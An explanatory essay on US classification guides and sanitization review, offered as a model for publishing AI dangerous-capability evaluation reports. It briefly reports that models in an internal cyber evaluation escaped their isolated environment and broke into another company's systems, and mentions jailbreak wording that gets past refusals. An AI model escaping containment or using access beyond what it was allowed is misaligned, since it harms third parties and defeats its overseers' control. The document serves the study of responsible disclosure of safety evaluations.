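# Classification Guides and Sanitization Review as Models for Publishing AI Evaluation Reports

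## What classification guides and AI evaluation reports are

A classification guide is a written, approved record of which details about a subject a government protects, at what level, why and for how long. In the United States, nuclear and defense agencies write guides for weapons, projects and programs, and reviewers look up details in them before marking a page secret or releasing it. AI evaluation reports are a much newer practice. A company or testing institute tests whether an AI model could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, then publishes an account of the test. Publishing is difficult because the evaluator has to show enough for outsiders to judge the claim without giving an attacker anything useful, and often the same paragraph would help both outsiders and attackers.

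*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer by Carter Musheno published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a study in which nonexperts tried to write viral-recovery protocols, meaning lab instructions for producing live virus. Participants who used a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. A skeptic would want to know which virus it was, what the graders counted as feasible, how the participants prompted the model and which of their mistakes it corrected. Somebody trying to make the virus would want the same details. Musheno advises developers to disclose enough about methods and limitations for an auditor to work with, and to leave out instructions that would enable misuse or expose intellectual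 property. That advice doesn't settle who decides what to leave out, or whether they would decide the same way next month. US agencies that handle nuclear and military secrets have to settle both questions in writing.

### Three levels, two legal bases

US agencies sort classified information into three levels, each with a damage standard that sets how severe the harm from disclosure would have to be. Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), which governs most US classification, contains one version of these standards. The Energy Department rule *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), also known as 10 CFR Part 1045, contains the other.

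| Level | Harm under the executive order | Harm under the nuclear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage to national security | The same, and the information must be vital to national security |
| Secret | Serious damage to national security | The same |
| Confidential | Damage to national security | Undue risk to the common defense and security |

Both versions count only harm that one could reasonably expect from disclosure and that the responsible official can identify or describe. The levels differ only in the severity of that harm, so an official can't justify Top Secret over Secret by arguing that the harm is more likely.

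The two versions exist because US secrecy has two legal bases. The executive order covers National Security Information. *Understanding Classification* (2012), a Department of Energy booklet for newly cleared staff, lists intelligence, nonproliferation studies and the vulnerabilities of installations as examples. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a statute, covers Restricted Data. This is all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of such material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or moved to another category. Two smaller nuclear categories have their own handling rules. Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite the name, concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, such as stockpile numbers and yields. Transclassified Foreign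 Nuclear Information concerns other countries' nuclear programs.

The legal basis affects when information becomes classified, how long it stays classified and whose information is covered. National Security Information becomes classified when an authorized official decides that it should. New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumed classified until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification rules on it. A defense official may protect an item of National Security Information for 25 years at most, whereas the nuclear rule forbids automatic declassification of Restricted Data. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls, produces or has others produce for it. Under the nuclear rule, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may also determine, in writing and without delegating the decision, that information a private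 person developed without a government contract is Restricted Data.

For AI evaluators, the treatment of private information matters most. A company's report on its own biology test is not government information unless the company did the work for the government, so the executive order doesn't cover it. But a test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may be covered by the rules on Restricted Data, because the definition of Restricted Data, on its face, doesn't depend on who wrote the data down, or on whether a person wrote it at all.

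Executive Order 13526 was still in force in early December 2026, and no successor had appeared by December 4. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees the classification system. Its director, Michael Thomas, signed new appeal procedures on August 17, 2026, and named the order as the source of the classification rules in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The nuclear rule, Part 1045, may now have an expiry date. On May 29 the Department of Energy (2026) published a measure under which the rule would lapse after five years unless the Secretary extended it. The measure was due to take effect on July 13 unless significant objections arrived first. The Atomic Energy Act would remain in force either way.

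### Original classification, derivative classification and the guide

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. The Department of Defense sets out its rules for these decisions in *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), a manual drafted to apply under Executive Order 13526 "or successor order". Only senior officials may make the decision, and only if the Secretary of Defense or another designated superior has authorized them by position and in writing. If someone challenges the decision, requests the document under the Freedom of Information Act or brings the matter before a court, the official should be ready to produce a written description of the specific damage that disclosure could cause. Every original decision has to go into a classification guide. If there is no time to update the guide,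 a memorandum can record the decision for up to a year.

Derivative classification applies an existing decision to a new document. Say an engineer writes a test report on a radar. A reviewer opens the radar's guide, finds that the maximum range is Secret, and marks the paragraph Secret without reassessing the damage disclosure could cause. Almost all classification is derivative. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) cites the last government-wide count, of 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, a ratio of more than 800 to one. The ratio is rough, since ISOO stopped reporting the totals after that because the agencies' data was so poor, but no plausible correction would bring the two figures close.

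An official's decision reaches the reviewer with the radar report through a classification guide. Section 1045.30 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines a guide as a written record of detailed instructions, approved by an appropriate authority, that "explicitly identifies whether ...". A guide usually concerns one system, plan, project or program. If the information is classified, the guide gives its level and category and, for National Security Information, how long it stays classified.

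Each entry in a classification guide covers one element of information, a specific detail or kind of detail, in a set format. The entry records whether that element is classified. If a guide lists a detail as unclassified, a reviewer can pass it without reopening the question. A list of only secrets wouldn't allow that, because a detail missing from it might be harmless, or nobody might have considered it.

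At the Energy Department, the guides also determine which documents get a public-release review. Any subject with a guide counts as a "classified subject area", and every document in such an area that is meant for the public must go to a central classification office, even when the author is sure it contains nothing secret. Days after President Obama signed Executive Order 13526, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) said agencies were using more than two thousand guides and described them as the system's "detailed operating instructions".

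Written guides have not made classification decisions uniform. Harper notes that the State Department sometimes approves a document for declassification but the CIA insists that it stay secret. She blames a lack of objective standards across and within agencies. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* describes an October 5, 2026 memo in which the Pentagon's deputy secretary blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications. He ordered a pilot of AI-aided tools that could become the department's single digital reference for all original classification decisions. An earlier Air Force notice had mentioned high error rates and frequent overclassification. Because a guide applies one decision many times, it also repeats any mistake in that decision.

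### What an evaluation write-up contains

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and is narrower than a test of general ability. In Musheno's account, a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, so the evaluator has to ask what the model adds to the tools an attacker already has. That depends on the attacker. A model that explains a lab technique does little for a novice with no lab or materials, but may do more for a trained team that has both.

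The result also depends on which step the evaluator tests. The 4.7 figure was about writing a protocol. A wet-lab trial with 153 participants tested whether mid-2025 models helped people do physical laboratory work, and found no significant effect on completing the multistage task. Both results can be right, but a reader who saw only one, without the details of the setup, would get the wrong idea.

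An evaluation write-up is any report of such a test, whether a developer's system card (the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks) or an outside evaluator's report. A full write-up describes the imagined attacker and the harm they are after, the tasks the model faced, how the testers got the best performance from it, how people or older tools did on the same tasks, the scores, and what the test could not measure. It may also describe how well the model's safeguards worked.

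Some of this is an information hazard, the risk that publishing true information will help someone cause harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, distinguished among hazards that come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from a general idea, and from drawing attention to something already public. Evaluation reports can contain all of these, mostly in four places.

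**Task text.** A question about why a laboratory procedure failed describes the procedure, and its grading key contains the fix. This is the most obvious hazard of the four. Evaluators also have reason to keep even harmless questions private, because developers may end up training later models on published questions, after which the test measures memory.

The **threat model** describes who the attacker is, what path they would follow and which obstacle the AI might remove. Without it, a score means very little. But describing the obstacles a model removes also gives attackers a list of what to ask it about, and that list can be dangerous even if every fact on it is in a textbook.

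Elicitation is the prompting, tools or extra training that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. Musheno points out that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise. Readers therefore need to know the elicitation method to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or inadequate testing, but an attacker can copy the method if the report describes it in full.

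**Model weaknesses.** Testers may find wording that gets past a model's refusals and may work for anyone until the developer fixes the problem. Cyber tests can also expose weaknesses in other organizations' systems. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. A precise description of such a vulnerability is dangerous until someone patches it and close to harmless afterwards. Instructions for making a biological virus don't become safer in that way, so a single rule on how long to withhold information wouldn't suit both.

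The US government has begun to bring some AI evaluation into the classification system. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes the order of June 2, 2026, in which President Trump told agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for the cyber abilities of AI models and gave the National Security Agency the job of deciding which models cross the threshold for a voluntary review. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), developers who take part will give the government access to a model 30 days before they release it to any other organization. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, so if its officials make original classification decisions about these tests, the Pentagon's manual requires them to record those decisions in a guide. The manual does not require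 this of a company that publishes a system card about its own tests.

### Ad hoc redaction

Sanitization means removing or rewriting protected details so that the rest of a document can be published. Redaction is sanitization that only deletes passages. Evaluators who have no written guide use ad hoc redaction, which means deciding what to protect separately for each report.

Even careful reviewers can reveal too much if they judge each report separately. Suppose a developer tests a model in March, and the reviewer cuts the prompts from the report but keeps the list of laboratory steps where the model helped most. In June, a different reviewer working on the next model's report decides that the list is the dangerous part, and therefore cuts it and keeps the prompts. Each report might be fine alone, but anyone who downloads both has the prompts and the list.

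Outsiders also can't tell whether the evaluator would have redacted the same passages if the model had scored differently. Letting a test's outcome decide whether a detail appears is called results-dependent withholding, and outsiders can't rule it out when redaction is ad hoc. If, before the test, the evaluator had written a list of what to withhold, outsiders could at least compare the redactions with that list.

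The main argument for ad hoc redaction is speed. A reviewer who reads the whole report can respond to a kind of test introduced since the last report, while a guide covers only what its drafters thought of. The Pentagon requires a review of each guide every five years, or sooner if the system changes significantly. Developers replace AI models within months, so a guide to AI evaluations would usually need review before the five years were up.

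## What an entry in a classification guide contains

The time it takes to write or revise a guide depends partly on how much each entry must contain, and entries in US defense guides contain a lot. The Department of Defense's 2025 manual prescribes a table with seven columns and three short statements beneath every classified entry. The statements explain why the department protects the detail and what people may say about it openly.

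The table follows a cover, a foreword that cites the legal authority for the guide and carries the approving official's signature, and a general section that covers matters such as how to challenge a decision. Drafters used to have more freedom with the table. The Department of Defense's *Instructions for Developing Security Classification Guides* (2013), which the 2025 manual replaced, strongly recommended one format but let drafters vary the columns and included four variations for them to copy. Its sample entries are still worth reading because they show how a drafter words an entry and where one entry stops and the next begins, though their levels and dates are only illustrations.

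### The seven columns

The first column names the **element of information**. Drafters have to word it narrowly enough that a reviewer doesn't need to ask the issuing office what it means. In the 2013 samples, a system's actual range and predicted range are separate entries, the first Secret and the second Unclassified. An element can be a connection between two things as well as a measurement. In another sample, the sensitivity and frequency coverage of a commercially available radio receiver are Unclassified because they are standard commercial characteristics, but the fact that the program uses this receiver is Secret.

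The second column gives the **level**, which must be Top Secret, Secret, Confidential, Unclassified or controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is sensitive information that isn't classified but that agencies must still protect.

The next column gives the **reason**, which the drafter picks from the eight kinds of information that section 1.4 of Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify. Paragraph (a) covers military plans, weapon systems and operations, (c) covers intelligence activities, sources and methods, and (g) covers the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and installations. The drafter leaves the column blank if the element is unclassified or if the entry sends the reader to another guide. The code explains little, since 1.4(a) covers both a missile's range and an invasion plan.

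The fourth column gives the **declassification date**, which can be a calendar date or an event. The event must be one that other people can verify, and the drafter adds a latest date in case it never happens. The Department of Defense gives the example "upon conclusion of mission or June 23, 2046, whichever is sooner". The date does not depend on the classification level, so a Top Secret detail can stay classified for a week and a Confidential one for 20 years.

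An official may set a period longer than the usual 25 years when first classifying information that would clearly reveal a human intelligence source or a key design concept of a weapon of mass destruction. The 2013 manual allowed up to 75 years for such information. Any other exemption needs approval from the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. The classification level can also drop in stages. In one 2013 sample, a system's maximum speed starts as Secret and drops to Confidential once the system reaches initial operational capability. In another, the delivery route for finished equipment becomes Confidential when planners choose it and Unclassified after the last delivery.

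**Dissemination controls**, in the fifth column, restrict which cleared people may see the information. NOFORN excludes foreign nationals, and REL TO lists the countries that may receive the information. The sixth column gives the **CUI category**, which applies only to unclassified elements. The last column, **remarks**, is free text, where a drafter might name another guide that governs the same detail or give the phone number of the office that does.

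### Value, Damage and Unclassified

The reason column holds only a short code, so the three statements underneath supply more detail. The Value statement explains why the information's role in supporting a mission justifies its level of protection. The Damage statement describes the harm to national security that the official expects from a leak. The Unclassified statement gives the user a way to address the subject in an unclassified document. If no safe way exists, the drafter writes "N/A", and the user knows to leave the subject out of unclassified documents.

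The Department of Defense includes a table of recurring themes in intelligence work that shows the statements filled in. One row concerns classified aspects of an agency's relationships with its partners:

| Part of the entry | Wording |
|---|---|
| Value | "Protects Intelligence Agency's accesses and relationships." |
| Damage | "Exposure could jeopardize the relationship or defeat the effectiveness of the mission." |
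| Unclassified | "Intelligence Agency has classified and unclassified accesses and relationships." |

A press officer could safely use the third sentence, but readers would learn little from it. Two other rows have nearly identical Damage statements, although one covers information that would lead an adversary to change its behavior and the other covers activity an adversary is trying to hide. Those statements don't help a reviewer who is unsure which row applies. These rows cover general themes, and a guide to a single radar should be more specific. Still, a drafter can fill in all three statements and tell the user very little.

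Carefully written statements help in borderline cases. A reviewer can't overrule the level, but knowing what harm the official had in mind makes it easier to judge whether a vague sentence in a report reveals the element at all. The Unclassified statement also gives authors a public version to copy, so that they reveal no more than it does. If twenty authors each wrote their own, their versions together would eventually give something away.

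### No ranges, one level per entry

A drafter may not write a range such as "U-S", meaning Unclassified to Secret, or say that something is Secret "at a minimum". If an element's level depends on what else the document reveals, the drafter has to list it separately for each level. The Department of Defense requires this because reviewers without enough detail make their own interpretations. Some will overclassify, which slows information sharing, and others will underclassify, which can lead to unauthorized disclosure.

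In 2013 the department still allowed a range if the drafter explained in the remarks when each level applied. But drafters can forget to write those conditions, and a range is useless without them, which is probably one reason the rule became stricter. Another may be that the department wants guides that a program can read. The 2025 manual has drafters supply their tables as an Excel workbook as a first step toward this, and a program can look up "Secret" much more easily than "U or S, see remarks".

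The table below takes three of the Department of Defense's 2013 samples and rewrites them under the stricter rule.

| Element in the 2013 sample | Level in the sample | The same guidance as separate entries |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of a target installation | C, TS | Identity, with no link to a specific collection operation: C. Identity, linked to a specific collection operation: TS |
| Maximum altitude | U or C | The general statement "in excess of 50,000 feet": U. Any other statement of maximum altitude: C |
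| Power requirement | U or S | Power requirement without the model number: U. Power requirement with the model number: S |

The separate entries make the table longer and add no new information, but they save the reviewer a step. A reviewer reading a report that names an installation and the operation against it can go straight to the second entry, instead of finding the element and then working out which half of a remark applies.

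Guides must also list unclassified elements, so that reviewers know nobody forgot them and can see where protection begins. In the 2013 samples, a writer may call an aircraft "supersonic" but not state its maximum speed, and may show the outside of an assembled electronic unit even though the unit itself is Confidential.

A document whose contents a guide lists as "Unclassified" must still pass a public-release review before publication, and the model instructions for a 2013 guide include a warning about this. Under the 2025 manual, declassification alone doesn't clear information for public release either.

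### When harmless items combine

Two unclassified facts can reveal a secret when they appear together. Classifying the combination is officially called classification by compilation, and the same rule covers classified items that need a higher level together than separately. The power requirement in the table is an example, since the figure is harmless until a document ties it to a particular model.

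Under the Department of Defense's rule, a combination of items can be classified only if it reveals something that the individual items don't. Officials should avoid classifying a collection merely because it gathers a lot of information in one place, unless they can describe the damage its disclosure would do. Without that condition, an official could classify almost any thorough report by arguing that an adversary would find it convenient. The official who approves the guide must make the decision and record it there, specifically enough that a reviewer knows which items are involved, what level they reach together and how long the classification lasts.

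An entry can protect a combination of items only if someone foresaw that combination and the entry also covers items that are already public. Otherwise, two separate reports can together reveal the secret, as they can under ad hoc redaction.

### Topics, bulletins and keystones

The Energy Department calls an element of information a topic. In its five-yearly review of guidance, the Department of Energy (2022) counted 128 guides, of which 88 contained topics on National Security Information. Those 88 guides had 3,374 such topics, or about 38 each, not counting topics on Restricted Data. The department doesn't put everything in a single guide because many people who need to know about one subject don't need to know about another.

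Getting everyone concerned to agree on a full guide can take a long time, so the department also issues bulletins. A bulletin is a guide with a narrow scope, often announcing one new decision, and the department adds it to the relevant full guide at the next revision. Defense officials use interim memoranda as a similar stopgap, and these must use the same table format as a guide.

Energy's topics carry background data. A *rationale* records the legal basis for the decision, explains how that basis applies to the information and identifies the original decision. The Pentagon asks for similar information in its reason column and its Value and Damage statements. A *genealogy* records how the topic changed from one revision to the next. *Links* connect a topic to the decision it implements and to topics in other guides that cover similar information. If officials change a decision about one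 detail, the links show guide writers which other entries need to change too. The defense manual requires drafters to look for overlapping guides and consult their owners, but the table has no column for such links, so a drafter would have to put them in the remarks.

The data also includes keystones, the department's name for basic statements of the specific information it is protecting. Suppose one topic covers the departure times of a convoy, another its radio procedures and a third the places where it buys fuel. All three might protect the same fact, where the convoy will be at a given hour, and that fact would be the keystone. A drafter who has it written down can test a proposed fourth topic by asking whether the detail it covers would help someone work out the convoy's position. The department reaffirmed the use of keystones in its 2022 review and revised the list.

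### Entries from a released guide

Few complete guides are public, but the Department of Energy's *Historical Records Declassification Guide* (2005), also known as CG-HR-3, is available in redacted form. It covers records that would otherwise be declassified automatically after 25 years. Reviewers use it to determine which details must stay secret longer, and for how long. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DOE Releases Historical Record* (2006), the guide sorts topics into 15 categories, including naval nuclear propulsion and chemical and biological defense, and marks each topic as classified or unclassified.

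Each topic has a number, a statement that typically begins "The fact that" or "Information reveals", and a decision. If the decision is to keep the information classified, the entry has the word "Retain" and a code in brackets. The Department of Energy (2006) released the guide's introduction, which explains four sample codes:

| Code after "Retain" | Why the information stays secret | When protection ends |
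|---|---|---|
| 25X2, 8; 6/30/35 | It would help with weapons of mass destruction, and would reveal current vulnerabilities or harm emergency plans | June 30, 2035 |
| 25X2; EV | It would help with weapons of mass destruction | When the event in the attached note occurs |
| 25X3; 40 | It would impair US codes and codebreaking | 40 years after the date of the document |
| 25X1-human | It identifies a human source | No automatic date |

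The note for the second code shows how carefully drafters have to word an event. Protection ends when the technology is no longer in use *and* the government has officially disclosed both the technology and its use. If the note had only the first condition, a reviewer could have revealed the existence of a retired system that the government had never acknowledged.

The guide also gives broad guidance, in ordinary prose, on which subjects contain information that needs longer protection. One item covers details of the systems that move nuclear weapons and materials around the country, such as secure trailers, operating procedures and vulnerabilities, but only for systems still in operation. For nuclear weapons accidents, the guide includes a summary history in an appendix and requires a classification review for anything beyond it, so an author who stays within the summary can use wording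 that officials have already considered.

### A complete invented entry

A town holds a treasure hunt every summer. The committee hides a brass bell, sells booklets of clues, and lets whoever finds the bell keep it. US officials couldn't classify any of this because it has nothing to do with national security, but the committee can write a guide in the defense format, using its own list of reasons for secrecy. On that list, H(a) means "location of a prize".

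| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Element of information | 3.2 Hiding place of the bell, to within 100 meters |
| Level | Secret |
| Reason | H(a) |
| Declassification date | When a finder brings the bell to the committee, or October 31, 2027, whichever comes first |
| Dissemination controls | Committee members only; not for booklet sponsors |
| CUI category | Blank, because the element is classified |
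| Remarks | For the district where the bell lies, see 3.1 |
| Value | People buy booklets because nobody knows where the bell is |
| Damage | A leak would end the hunt early, and the committee would have to refund the booklets |
| Unclassified | The bell is inside the town limits, on land that is open to the public |

The wording "to within 100 meters" matters. If the element were "information about the bell", it would cover the booklet the committee wants to sell. The entry also needs neighbors:

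| Element of information | Level | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 District where the bell lies | Confidential | A leak would shorten the hunt without ending it |
| 3.3 Hiding places in earlier years | Unclassified | Finders have already told the newspaper |
| 5.1 Volunteers' home phone numbers | CUI | Category: privacy |
| 6.1 Volunteer schedule combined with hardware receipts, if together they show where the bell is | Secret | Each is Unclassified alone |

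If someone drafts a poster announcing that the bell is in the harbor district, the reviewer finds entry 3.1, sees that the district is Confidential, and offers the Unclassified statement from 3.2 instead. Entry 6.1 applies the rule on combinations. The schedule shows that one volunteer spent Friday at the boathouse, and a receipt shows that she bought a waterproof box that morning, so together they point to the hiding place. The committee couldn't classify a complete archive of clues from past hunts just because it was far larger, since it would reveal nothing new about this year's bell.

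The bell's location is what the Department of Energy would call the keystone, and all the classified entries protect it. Even the Unclassified statement reveals a little, because hunters who read it can stop searching private gardens. The committee has to decide whether that is acceptable before it approves the entry.

### Why unclassified guides stay closed

The Department of Defense doesn't clear its classification guides for public release even when they contain nothing classified, because a collection of unclassified entries may identify critical information. In that case, the department may protect the guide as controlled unclassified information (CUI). The standard for classifying a combination of unclassified entries is higher, since an official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause.

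The worry is reasonable. Even if the treasure hunt committee deleted every place name from its guide, a hunter who read entry 6.1 would still learn to look for receipts and volunteer schedules. A guide lists what its owner cares about in order of importance, and the Value and Damage statements explain why those things matter.

Numbers make the problem worse. In one 2013 sample for a thermal sensor, resolutions above 0.25 degrees are Unclassified and finer ones are Secret. From a real entry like that, a rival would learn that resolutions finer than 0.25 degrees are sensitive. The Department of Defense therefore advised drafters that year to name the type of performance and normally leave out the figures, and warned that a statement with a limiting figure might itself need classification. Some entries have to reveal the fact they protect. In another sample's hypothetical case, two European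 countries have secretly let US aircraft fly over their territory. Reviewers can't apply the entry unless it names both countries, so the whole guide would be Secret.

The Department of Energy used a similar argument for the passages it removed from CG-HR-3. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists requested the guide under the Freedom of Information Act in February 2006 and received the redacted copy that June. In its covering letter, the department said that releasing the rest would let terrorists see how it protected the information and get around the protections. It relied on exemption 2 of the Act, which concerns an agency's internal rules and practices. The Supreme Court rejected that broad use of the exemption in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), so an agency would now need another legal ground.

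Requests for weapons guides can take much longer. Greenewald (2015) reports in *Weapons Classification Guide* that he requested a 63-page 1960 guide in 1999 and received it about eight years later, still heavily classified.

When guides are secret, outsiders can't check whether a reviewer followed the entries or whether the entries make sense. The Pentagon reviews its guides every five years and publishes an unclassified version of the report, which summarizes the review without printing the tables. If AI evaluators wanted readers to compare a redacted report with a list written before the test, they would have to publish at least part of that list, as the Energy Department did with CG-HR-3.

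## How drafters decide which details to protect

Before a drafter can list a detail as classified, an official has to decide that it needs protection. For defense information, the official works roughly in this order. The official checks that the information is eligible, finds out what other people already know, and identifies which details give the United States an advantage. The official then describes the damage that leaking each detail would do, judges how serious that damage would be, and estimates how long the detail will stay sensitive.

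Suppose the Army has paid a company to build a trailer that turns seawater into drinking water and uses a third less fuel per liter than anything on sale. The improvement comes from a new coating on the filters, and the rest of the trailer is ordinary pumps and pipes.

### Which information is eligible

The drafter first checks that the detail can legally be classified. It must be government information, fit a category in section 1.4 of the executive order, and be something that could cause damage an official can describe if it were disclosed. The Department of Defense also requires that no other official has already classified the detail, so the drafter searches the department's index of existing guides.

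The trailer's design counts as government information because the company developed it under contract. An earlier model that the company designed with its own money wouldn't count.

Officials cannot classify some information even if releasing it would cause damage. This includes basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. They also can't classify information to hide an embarrassment, or classify an unmodified commercial part, even if the whole product depends on it, so the trailer's pump stays unclassified.

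An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify something must leave it unclassified. The official decides how much doubt is significant, so the rule helps mainly when officials are willing to admit they are unsure. It hardly applies to information from foreign governments, because officials presume that leaking it would do damage.

### What other people already know

In the Defense Department's view, nobody can make a reasonable decision about technical information without knowing what people have already achieved, what they are attempting and who they are. The drafter consults technical and intelligence specialists and tries to establish:

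- what anyone has published, in the United States or abroad;
- what Americans know but haven't published, some of which may be classified;
- what friendly and unfriendly countries know but haven't published;
- how much foreign countries know about the unpublished American work.

Drafters can easily overlook what a rival already knows. If a rival has learned that the Army has a working coating, there is little point in keeping the coating's existence secret. The rival may still not know what the coating is made of, so its composition could be worth protecting.

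Arvin Quist, who worked on classification at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, argued in the second volume of *Security Classification of Information* (1993) that classification can be effective only if the government controls the information. He also separated subjective information, such as plans and decisions, from objective information, such as facts about nature. The Army can change a delivery date if it leaks, and nobody can discover the date through laboratory work. But a foreign chemist can discover the coating independently, and the Army can't change the chemistry after a leak. Secrecy therefore only delays others from learning a fact of nature, and the length of the delay depends on how close they are to discovering it.

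A leak after the official's decision doesn't automatically declassify the detail. The official has to reassess it immediately and may conclude that it is no longer sensitive or that protecting it is no longer realistic.

An AI company could search existing publications before writing its own guide. It would have more trouble finding out what potential attackers know but haven't published, since it has no intelligence service to ask.

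### The ten analyses

Appendix 5A of the Department of Defense's manual sets out ten analyses, each a group of questions, to help drafters find the details that give the country an advantage. The table lists a main question from each analysis, with an answer for the water trailer.

| Analysis | Main question | Answer for the trailer |
|---|---|---|
| Performance or capability | What does it do better, faster or more cheaply than anything like it? | It uses a third less fuel per liter |
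| Uniqueness | What does only the United States know? | The composition of the coating |
| Technological lead time | How much sooner could others get there if they knew the details? | Up to two years, if they knew which coating works |
| Element of surprise | When will the surprise be lost? | There is none, since soldiers use the trailer in the open |
| Vulnerabilities and weaknesses | Where can it fail, and would knowing that help an enemy? | It stops when the filters wear out |
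| Specifications | Would size, weight or materials reveal an advantage? | Size and weight wouldn't, but the coating's ingredients would |
| Critical elements | What really makes it work? | The coating |
| Manufacturing technology | Which production methods are new and essential? | The temperature at which the coating sets |
| Associations | What would a link to other programs, companies or public facts reveal? | The supplier's name leads to its patents on similar coatings |
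| Ability to protect | Would classifying it keep it secret, and for how long? | Probably, until a rival gets hold of a used filter |

Under **performance**, the drafter also asks whether stating what the system can do would prompt another country to copy it or plan countermeasures, but must consider whether the government should publicize the performance as a show of force. This is the only one of the ten analyses in which publishing a detail counts as a possible advantage.

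The **uniqueness** questions distinguish a unique product from a unique use of an ordinary one. If the trailer worked because someone found a clever way to run a standard pump, drafters would protect that method.

There are ten questions about **lead time**, and the most useful is which details would have shortened the work if the team had known them at the start. Suppose the coating took six years to develop, and the team spent two of them on coatings that failed. A rival who learned which coating works could skip those two years without seeing the recipe. A list of the failed coatings would also save a rival time, but a drafter who thought only about the finished trailer might overlook it. The drafter also asks whether news of the achievement would lead other countries to speed up their own research.

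Drafters consider **surprise** for things that lose much of their value once an enemy has seen them. For **vulnerabilities**, they ask whether anyone can hide the weakness or whether it is inherent in the system. They also ask whether someone could use artificial intelligence to gather scattered data and work out the capability from it.

The **specifications**, **critical elements** and **manufacturing** questions overlap, and for the trailer they all lead back to the coating. A detail that keeps coming up is probably close to what the government needs to protect. The **association** questions cover links to public information and to other programs, and they help drafters find details that would look harmless in any other setting, such as the supplier's name.

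**Ability to protect** is the analysis most likely to remove a detail from the list. Anyone standing near the trailer can measure it and hear how loud it is, so classifying its size or noise would achieve nothing. The drafter also asks whether some other measure would work as well as classification. For the coating, the Army could collect and destroy used filters.

Drafters can use engineers' drawings to see which component carries which design data. To avoid missing anything, they can also go through a list of just over a hundred kinds of detail that may need protection, from maximum altitude to spare parts. The list has separate items for a test's dates, location, objectives, plans, required equipment, output, results and schedule. An AI evaluator could separate them the same way, since a test's objective may be safe to publish when its raw output isn't, or the other way round.

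The ten analyses produce candidates for protection. The analyses have no scores or weights, so two drafters could give the same answers and still come up with different lists. An official then has to apply the damage test to each candidate.

### How serious the damage would be

The official has to judge damage separately for each element. A good description of the damage includes who would use the information, how they would use it and what the United States would lose. "Disclosure could harm the program" includes none of these. An official might instead write that an enemy who knew when the trailer's filters wear out could attack the next delivery and leave a base without drinking water.

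Officials can choose the level using the general wording about damage and serious damage, but the Department of Defense also gives them a more practical test based on how much of an organization's work would stop.

| Level | Effect on operations | Examples of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | The organization can't perform one or more primary functions | Obstacles to developing policy |
| Secret | It can't perform a significant proportion of them | Disruption of foreign relations; disclosure of significant military plans |
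| Top Secret | Catastrophic loss of an operation, capability or service | Armed aggression against the United States or its allies; loss of life |

Information that would let an enemy stop one delivery, leaving one base without water, fits Confidential. If the same information would let the enemy cut off most of the bases in a region, Secret would fit better.

The examples don't always agree with the rest of the table. Loss of life appears only under Top Secret, but an attack on a delivery could easily kill the driver. Officials who followed that example literally would have to classify a lot of routine supply information as Top Secret. The examples are guidelines, so an official can judge by the wider effect instead, and two officials might well choose different levels for the same information.

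### How long it will last

The official bases the period on how long the detail will stay sensitive, and some of the ten analyses already include that estimate. In the lead-time analysis, the drafter estimates how long the lead will be a real advantage and how long it is practical to protect it. If specialists expect other countries to have a similar coating in about four years, there is little reason to classify the recipe for the full 25 years. In the surprise analysis, the drafter estimates when the surprise will end, which could serve as the event in the entry.

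Military operations usually need the most secrecy at the start. The date a unit receives its equipment or the number of people an operation will need may matter a great deal beforehand and very little afterwards. The Defense Department therefore tells officials to consider lowering the classification level of such details, or declassifying them, after a certain date or event.

The official can therefore protect details of the same machine for different periods. The coating recipe might need protection for four years, and how long the filters last might need protection for as long as the Army uses them.

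Restricted Data has no automatic end date, so the Energy Department reviews every guide that contains it at least once every five years and must declassify any topic that no longer meets the criteria for protection.

### The criteria and presumptions for Restricted Data

Section 1045.70 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out how the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification decides whether to classify new nuclear information. The information can become Restricted Data only if one could reasonably expect its release to create an undue risk to the common defense and security. The director first checks that no prohibition on classification applies, such as the one covering information that bears solely on the environment or on public or worker health and safety. The director then checks whether the information is in an area that officials generally presume to be classified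 or unclassified, and finally considers seven criteria.

One criterion is whether the information is so widely known, or so obvious to knowledgeable people, that classifying it would make the whole system less credible. Four concern harm. The director asks whether publication would:

- help someone develop countermeasures or otherwise put a US weapon at risk;
- significantly help an adversary make nuclear weapons or the materials for them;
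- help terrorists obtain or use a nuclear weapon or nuclear material;
- damage US foreign relations.

The other two factors are possible benefits of publication. The director considers whether it would serve the public welfare, including public discussion, education and economic growth, and whether it would help a government program by cutting its costs or making it more acceptable to the public. As with defense information, the director can't classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to.

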